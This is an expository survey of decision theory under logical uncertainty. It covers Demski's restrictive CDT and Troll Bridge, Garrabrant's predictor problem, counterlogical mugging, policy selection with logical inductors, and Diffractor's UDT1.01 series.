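
### Demski's diagnosis

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (April 2021), Demski blames what he calls the inferential theory of counterfactuals, which says that an agent should work out the consequences of an action just as it would those of new information. An agent with credences conditions on the action, and an agent that relies on proofs adds it as an axiom. Demski regards this theory as the main intuition behind EDT but thinks it is probably wrong. If an agent has proved that crossing leads to −10 and then supposes that it crosses, the theory requires it to conclude that it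 gets −10.

He contrasts it with a subjective theory, which he attributes to Eisenstat. The mathematicians who worked out the axioms of probability only had to say which combinations of beliefs are coherent, not which beliefs are correct. The subjective theory similarly allows a wide range of counterfactuals and looks for a few constraints that rational ones must satisfy.

Demski calls the most tolerant version permissive CDT. It adds a basic counterfactual, C(X | Y), which means that X would hold if Y did. If C(X | Y) and Y are both true, X must be true, so an agent can test a counterfactual by making Y true. Any further axioms must be weak enough to allow an agent to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The agent always takes the action that looks best by its counterfactuals. It has no chicken rule, and it experiments only when it expects to gain more from the information than it loses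 by experimenting.

A permissive CDT agent can cross the bridge, because even with a proof that crossing leads to −10, it doesn't have to expect −10 if it were to cross. But its counterfactual expectations can also differ from its conditional ones in ordinary decisions, which exposes it to Demski's Dutch book. Demski therefore rejects permissive CDT, and reports that Eisenstat, who had favoured something like it, came to accept the Dutch-book argument.

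Demski proposes restrictive CDT, which adds constraints so that, given good feedback, the counterfactual expectations an agent learns approach its conditional ones. The constraints must not force the two to agree at all times, because proofs would then control the counterfactuals again. Demski says the two should match in the real world but need not match "hypothetically".

Suppose an agent's counterfactual and conditional expectations are both 10 for crossing and 0 for staying. Because they agree, no one can Dutch-book the agent. Now suppose, as in the first step of the Troll Bridge argument, that P is provable. Then the conditional expectation for crossing falls to −10, but the counterfactual expectation can remain 10. The agent would then cross because crossing looked good, the troll would leave the bridge alone, and U would be 10. So PA can't show that a proof of P would make P true.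 Löb's theorem therefore doesn't apply, no proof of P appears, and the actual conditional expectation for crossing stays at 10.

One could design a troll that blows up the bridge whenever the two expectations differ. Demski replies that this troll would punish any agent that decides differently from an EDT agent. EDT agents don't cross, so no agent could cross safely, and staying would not be a mistake.

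### What is missing

Demski writes that he has "not yet concretely constructed any way out". In his example, the two expectations happen to agree. He has no set of constraints that would make them agree through learning without also forcing the counterfactuals to follow proofs.

He explains the difficulty with a repeated Newcomb's problem that has a perfect predictor, $1 in the small box, and $10 or nothing in the big one. Suppose the market assigns probability 0.5 to the agent taking one box. Most of the money backs the causal hypothesis that the contents are fixed before the choice. A rival trader backs the logical hypothesis that taking one box yields $10 and taking both yields $1. The table shows the expected payoffs under each hypothesis before the choice, and after the agent has taken one box and received $10.

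| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Causal, one box | 5 | 10 |
| Causal, both boxes | 6 | 11 |
| Logical, one box | 10 | 10 |
| Logical, both boxes | 1 | 1 |

The rival correctly predicted what the agent would receive. It bought a claim on the one-box payoff at 5, which is now worth 10. But it also sold a claim on the two-box payoff at 6, and that claim is now priced at 11, because the market price reflects the news that the big box was full and still follows the causal hypothesis. With equal bets, the gain of 5 and the loss of 5 cancel out. So a trader with the right hypothesis doesn't get richer, and the agent may never learn to take one box. A reader thought the rival might profit after all. Demski had not proved otherwise and said he would be glad to be wrong.

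If bets on the action not taken were called off, as conditional bets are, the rival would keep its gain. But the price of an ordinary conditional bet must reflect what has been proved. Such a bet combines a bet that the agent crosses and gets 10 with a hedge that returns the stake if the agent stays. Once someone proves that crossing leads to −10, the first bet is worthless, whether or not the agent ever crosses.

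Demski suggests combining the two parts into a single contract that pays out only after the agent has acted. A trader who relied on the proof would then make money only if the agent crossed and the bridge exploded. He admits this sounds like "a huge hack". It would also mean abandoning the ratio formula for conditional probability even where the agent isn't dividing by zero.

The most serious criticism of the proposal came from a reader who asked how to calculate the counterfactuals. Suppose they come from a separate system of reasoning, X, and the troll blows up the bridge if X is inconsistent. If X has rules of inference like PA's, the argument can be repeated inside X. To avoid this, X must lack something that PA has, and the reader wondered why not use the weaker logic for everything. Demski called this a serious concern. He intends X to be extremely weak, but he accepts that an agent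 with the wrong starting beliefs might still refuse to cross, because his proposal makes crossing rationally permissible but not compulsory.

Another reader suggested that the agent accept only proofs in which its action causes the utility, given a causal order among logical facts. This would rule out inferring that PA is inconsistent from the agent's crossing, but someone would have to supply the causal order.

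Later commenters on Demski's 2021 post asked whether anyone had done the mathematics. One described an unfinished theory of logical counterfactuals under which an agent crosses the bridge and cooperates with a copy of itself. Under this theory, if the agent explores, and nothing treats explored actions differently from chosen ones, its counterfactual expectations equal its conditional ones. But the theory did not explain how an agent would learn these counterfactuals from experience.

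## How much logic should the agent already know when it conditions?

A conditioning agent has to be uncertain about its own output, but an agent that is uncertain about everything can't form useful expectations. Suppose a logical inductor is reasoning about the prisoner's dilemma against a similar program. Cooperating is worth 3m and defecting is worth 5 − 4m, where m is the probability that the outputs match. At first the inductor hasn't noticed that the programs are alike. Later it notices, and finally it works out that both programs cooperate.

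| Stage | Credence in cooperating | Credence in a match | Expected from cooperating | Expected from defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Middle | 0.5 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| Late | 1 | 1 | 3 | undefined |

In the early stage, the agent would defect because it knows too little about the consequences. In the late stage, it knows the consequences but also knows that it won't defect, so it has no conditional expectation for defecting. It can compare the two actions sensibly only in the middle stage, and it needs a way to recognize that stage.

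### A bit that the predictor doesn't know

Knowledge can also harm an agent whose conditional expectations are all defined and accurate. Garrabrant describes such a case as the second obstacle to using logical inductors for decisions. The first is that an agent can't observe the results of actions it doesn't take.

Every day, the agent learns a random bit b, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and then takes the $5 or the $10. A much more powerful predictor knows exactly what the agent would do given either value of b, but doesn't learn b itself until much later. Let Q(A = 5 | b = 0) be the predictor's credence that the agent takes the $5, given that b is 0. The agent's utility is

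U = (A + b × 100 × Q(A = 5 | b = 0)) / 1000.

The agent gets slightly more for taking the $10. On days when b is 1, it also gets a large bonus if the predictor predicts that it would have taken the $5 had b been 0. This predictor can foresee exploration, so the difficulty in Garrabrant's earlier Newcomblike example doesn't arise. The table shows what each policy yields, ignoring exploration.

| If b = 0 | If b = 1 | Utility when b = 0 | Utility when b = 1 | Average |
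|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $10 | 0.005 | 0.110 | 0.0575 |
| $5 | $5 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.055 |
| $10 | $10 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| $10 | $5 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.0075 |

The best policy is to take the $5 when b is 0 and the $10 when b is 1, but an agent that conditions after learning b takes the $10 every day and averages 0.010. When b is 0, there is no bonus, so the $10 yields 0.010 and the $5 yields 0.005. When b is 1, the bonus depends on what the agent would have done if b had been 0. Today's action doesn't affect that, so the $10 again yields 0.005 more. Exploring wouldn't help, because the agent's expectations are already correct.

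If the agent did not know b, it would have to act the same way in both cases. It would expect 0.055 conditional on taking the $5 and 0.010 conditional on taking the $10, so it would take the $5. This agent loses most of its utility by learning b, even though the best policy uses b.

Garrabrant compares the problem to keeping secrets. Someone with nothing to hide may refuse to answer questions, even though refusing does her some social harm, so that her silence reveals nothing when she does have a secret. *UDT1.01*, a series of posts that the LessWrong contributor Diffractor began in 2024, describes Garrabrant doing this in the party game One Night Ultimate Werewolf, where he won't say which team he is on, whether or not he is the werewolf.

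An agent that could foresee all this would want to bind itself before learning b, or rewrite its own code, so that it would take the $5 when b was 0. Garrabrant considers it a bad sign when an agent using one decision theory would rather use another.

### Choosing from the prior

The Bayesian remedy is updateless choice. The agent goes back to its prior, in which b is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and compares policies instead of actions. It picks the policy in the first row of the table and follows it after learning b.

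An agent could also evaluate one part of a policy at a time, by conditioning its prior on a supposition of the form "if I observe o, I do a". What this means isn't obvious, because the supposition is not an ordinary event. For example, the prior might give the agent a 99 per cent chance of taking the $10 when b is 0, while the agent supposes that it would take the $5.

One method is to interpret the supposition as "either b is 1 or I take the $5". Conditioning on this removes the cases where b is 0 and the agent takes the $10, which had probability 0.495. The agent's credence that b is 0 falls from 0.5 to 0.005 / 0.505, or about 0.01. The agent would conclude that adopting the policy makes b almost certain to be 1, although b is a fair coin.

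Another method sets P(A = 5 | b = 0) to 1 and leaves the credence that b is 0 at 0.5. Both methods give the distribution closest to the prior among those in which the agent takes the $5 whenever b is 0. Their results differ because the usual measure of closeness, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, depends on which distribution one measures from.

Leaving the probability of b unchanged is clearly better here. But an agent that always uses this method believes that its policy can't affect what it observes, which is false in XOR blackmail, where the owner's policy determines whether she gets a letter. One could apply the supposition both to the agent and to any copy of it that the predictor simulates, so that one copy's action can affect what another observes. The agent would then have to know in advance where all its copies are.

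### Why a logical inductor has no prior to return to

An updateless agent needs a prior that is uncertain about the relevant fact and sensible about everything else. Such a prior is easy to specify for a coin flip, but an ordinary Bayesian prior can't be uncertain about a mathematical fact because it assigns probability 1 to every logical truth.

A logical inductor's prices for mathematical statements change as theorems are proved and as traders, who may each use a different method of calculation, gain or lose money. Its later prices are not its earlier prices conditioned on the theorems proved in between, so the agent can't remove its knowledge of one digit of π from today's prices. It can return to an earlier day's prices, but those will also be less accurate about many other things.

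Researchers have also considered universal inductors, which are given no theorems and form a probability distribution that can later be conditioned on axioms or digits. Garrabrant says they do not work for this purpose, although they look more like a prior. To see the difficulty, suppose such an inductor runs without limit and gives the entire infinite sequence of π's digits a probability of one in a million. Conditioning on each digit eliminates some rival sequences but never the true one. Eventually nearly all the remaining probability is on the true sequence, so the inductor assigns high probability to the correct values of digits it has not yet conditioned on, including the one it was meant to be uncertain about.

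### Counterlogical mugging

In the counterfactual mugging problem, a reliable predictor named Omega tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it gives the agent $10,000 only if the agent would have paid on tails. A policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 on average, but an agent that has already seen tails gains nothing by paying.

*Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (Vladimir Nesov, 2009) replaces the coin with a digit of π, a version now called counterlogical mugging. Omega announces that the 10,000th decimal digit of π is 8 and asks the agent for $100 because 8 is even. If the digit had been odd, Omega says, it would have given the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid for an even digit. An agent that hasn't calculated the digit expects the same $4,950 from a policy of paying. Once the agent knows the digit, the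 case where it gets $10,000 is logically impossible.

*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* argues for paying, using the example of an AI that has to write a program to face Omega on its behalf. The AI can't calculate the millionth digit of π, but the program will be able to. Deciding whether the program pays when asked amounts to deciding whether to accept a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. An AI that bets on unknown digits as it would on coins will accept. If it would refuse to pay after calculating the digit itself, it has a reason to replace itself with a program that pays.

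Omega's side of the problem is harder to make sense of, because if the digit is odd, Omega has to work out what the agent would have done if it were even. Nesov imagines Omega replacing the step of the agent's program that computes the digit's parity with the opposite answer, then running the rest. A commenter replied that there is no objective answer to what a program would do if a digit of π were different. The result depends on how Omega makes the edit, so an agent that knew Omega's code would rewrite its own code to make the result favourable.

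The same commenter asked whether the agent should also pay if Omega used the parity of 1, or of 0, instead of a remote digit. Nesov thought the cases differed in degree, because a program's knowledge of the 10,000th digit may come from a single procedure that Omega can easily replace, whereas the fact that 1 is odd affects much more of the program's reasoning. A comment on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* adds that if the agent checks the digit, what it would do after verifying a falsehood is undefined.

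People trying to build a fixed prior over mathematics met the same difficulty. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) describes an attempt that gives each complete theory, consistent or not, a quality equal to the probability that it satisfies a randomly chosen consistency condition. A statement's quality is that of the best theory containing it. This approach has trouble when Omega must evaluate a statement about what the agent would do if a digit of π were different.

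The problem doesn't need a counterpossible. Suppose that at first nobody can calculate a certain digit, but later everyone can. At the earlier time, Omega sets p to its credence that the agent will later pay $1, conditional on the digit being odd. If the digit turns out to be even, Omega gives the agent $10 with probability p. If it is odd, the agent may pay Omega $1. An agent that is certain to pay in the odd case expects 0.5 × $10 − 0.5 × $1 = $4.50, and one that is certain to refuse expects nothing. Omega only has to condition on something it still considers possible, as Garrabrant's predictor does with b. The agent still has to decide whether to pay after learning that the digit is odd.

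### Averaging over a sequence of problems

One way to justify paying is to treat the digit as one of many. Demski's *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* (2017) describes an agent that faces a sequence of decision problems and keeps a finite list of strategies. The agent follows one strategy until another's average payoff so far would have been higher by more than a small margin ε, then switches to that one. If Omega uses consecutive digits of π, about half of which are odd, always paying averages about $4,950 and always refusing averages $0.

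Demski proves that the agent's long-run average comes within ε of the best listed strategy's, provided that each strategy's average converges and early mistakes don't matter forever. But the agent needs to calculate what it would have earned by following other strategies, and Demski assumes it has a trustworthy system for doing this. The approach therefore depends on a solution to the problem that conditioning was meant to avoid.

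The agent's answer also depends on which sequence is used. If the sequence contains only even digits, always paying averages −$100, so the agent learns to refuse, although it faces the same request each time. Demski suggests that the choice of sequence acts as a prior, and recommends the broader sequence unless there is a reason to prefer another. Demski agreed with a reader who compared the averaging to artificial logical uncertainty, and said it was like pretending not to know which problem in the sequence one is facing.

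### Choosing on one day and acting on another

Later that year, Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, proposed a method that returns to conditional expectations. On day n, the agent does the following:

1. It goes back to the prices of a much earlier day, f(n).
2. It uses those prices to calculate its expected utility conditional on adopting each policy. A policy here is a program that takes the prices of day n and outputs an action.
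3. It runs the best policy on the prices of day n. (Occasionally it explores by picking a policy at random.)

In Garrabrant's problem, one policy is to read b from the current prices, then take the $5 if b is 0 and the $10 if b is 1. An agent that compared policies using prices from before b was known would choose this policy. Those early prices provide the uncertainty that conditioning requires, and the agent still uses its later knowledge when it acts.

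Demski gives the logarithm as an example of a suitable f. If the logarithm is base 2 and rounded down, an agent on day 1,000,000 would choose its policy using the prices from day 19. Those prices may not cover sentences about a day that far ahead, so the agent estimates how well each policy does on an unspecified day x with f(x) = 19. It must use the same estimate for every day from 524,288 to 1,048,575.

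Demski argues that, with enough time, such an agent pays in counterlogical mugging as long as the digit is too hard for the market of day f(n) to calculate. It refuses to pay in XOR blackmail, and it takes one box in a version of Newcomb's problem where the predictor has less computing time than the agent but enough to work out which policy the agent will choose. For the prisoner's dilemma, Demski only guesses that two such agents might each cooperate with a probability slightly higher than the one they assign to the other cooperating.

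Demski expects the method to fail in Troll Bridge, because as long as f(n) keeps growing, the early market eventually finds the proof against crossing. (Paul Christiano doubted this, and asked what would happen if a trader with 90 per cent of the initial money wanted to cross.)

### How early is early enough?

Demski calls policy selection a "dirty trick", mainly because nothing determines f. If f grows more slowly, the agent pays for digits that are easier to calculate, but it takes longer to reach sensible policies and has to take stranger possibilities seriously. In one of Demski's examples, a creator runs an agent only after checking that it will plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant them, but it prefers planting to never having existed. For policy selection to recommend planting, the agent has to choose its policy before it knows that it exists.

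The earliest stage is rarely the best. Suppose Omega pays the agent $2 if a bit is 1, provided the agent would have paid $1 if the bit had been 0. Before deciding, the agent can look at a second bit, which matches the first 75 per cent of the time. If the agent is always willing to pay, it averages 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50. If it looks first and is willing to pay only when the second bit is 1, it averages 0.5 × (0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1) = $0.625.

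Looking helps only if Omega holds the second bit fixed when it considers what the agent would have done. If Omega imagines both bits coming out as 0, the agent that looked would have refused, so it gets nothing in the cases where it should have won $2. An agent therefore wants to learn everything Omega holds fixed and nothing else, but it may not know which facts those are until it has thought about them.

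Years later, in the comments on Demski's post, Richard Ngo asked whether the agent could use the prices from an even earlier day, f(f(n)), to decide how to use those from day f(n). Martín Soto replied that extra levels give more protection against learning the wrong things, but leave more to a very early and foolish stage of the agent. He thinks the problem has no general solution, because solving it would require already knowing which information to learn. Demski would rather look to human intuitions about which facts to ignore. The agent could give up control to beings we don't think exist if it ignores too much, or miss chances to cooperate if it ignores too little.

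### Asking an earlier stage about later questions

In a series of posts, Diffractor tries to replace a fixed schedule with a rule. *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea*, the fourth post, recommends that the agent use its current beliefs to judge what an action will cause. To judge how the action would affect a course of events that did not occur, such as a digit coming out odd, the agent should use the beliefs it had at the last stage before it knew which way things would go. At later stages, the agent has no reason to care about what it knows didn't happen, and at earlier stages it would prefer to wait and decide with more information.

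In Garrabrant's problem, that stage comes just before the agent learns b. The stage may be harder to identify for a digit of π, because the price of "the digit is even" could rise from 0.5 to 0.7 to 1 over many days. The rule also lets the agent break the commitment if an action's ordinary effects turn out to be far more important than the agent expected at the earlier stage.

Diffractor argues that an agent usually does better by waiting. The argument assumes that committing to an action now is worth no more than the agent expects the same action to be worth later, which the post calls dubious. The assumption fails against a simple opponent who can see a commitment made now but can't predict what the agent will do once it knows more.

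Planning for everything in advance is not practical either. With two possible observations and two actions in each of ten rounds, an agent can face 1,023 situations and has 2¹⁰²³ policies, or about 9 × 10³⁰⁷. *UDT1.01* adds that describing how the world responds to each policy takes a huge amount of information, which people hide by calling it the prior. The results of an agent's own calculations are observations too, so a plan for reacting to all of them would be even larger.

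An agent that relies on an earlier stage also needs that stage's probabilities for sentences that had not yet been priced. A standard logical inductor can't provide them, because on any day its traders have bet on only a limited number of sentences, and the price of each may depend on the prices of all the others. Diffractor's design sorts sentences into levels by length, and traders carry money up from the lowest level. When they bet on a sentence, they may look only at prices of sentences of the same length or shorter, and only from that day or earlier. Finding the price an early market would have given a long sentence therefore requires solving only finitely many problems of finite size.

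The early stage may think about a question for a time proportional to the question's length, which gives an answer to the old question of where to stop. That is too little time to calculate the trillionth digit of π, so the agent pays when asked about that digit. The early stage can tell at once that 206,892,346 is even, so the agent keeps its money when asked whether it is.

Because of the restriction, traders can't correct the price of a short sentence by looking at the prices of longer ones, so some of the arguments showing that a logical inductor's prices are reasonable don't apply. There is also no guarantee for extremely long sentences, because a trader that keeps enough money for the lower floors has little left for the highest ones. Diffractor did not manage to combine this inductor with the decision rule. According to the series page, the eighth of ten posts will present an algorithm,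 but Diffractor has published only five there.

Demski has more recently studied which kinds of updateless agent would keep their own way of deciding. *Understanding Trust* sketches basic "tiling" results for several versions of updateless decision theory. These results concern which properties of an agent persist over time even if it can modify itself. The essay *Coherent Care* argues against the forms of CDT and EDT that update on everything they learn, but leaves room for theories that update on only some things.
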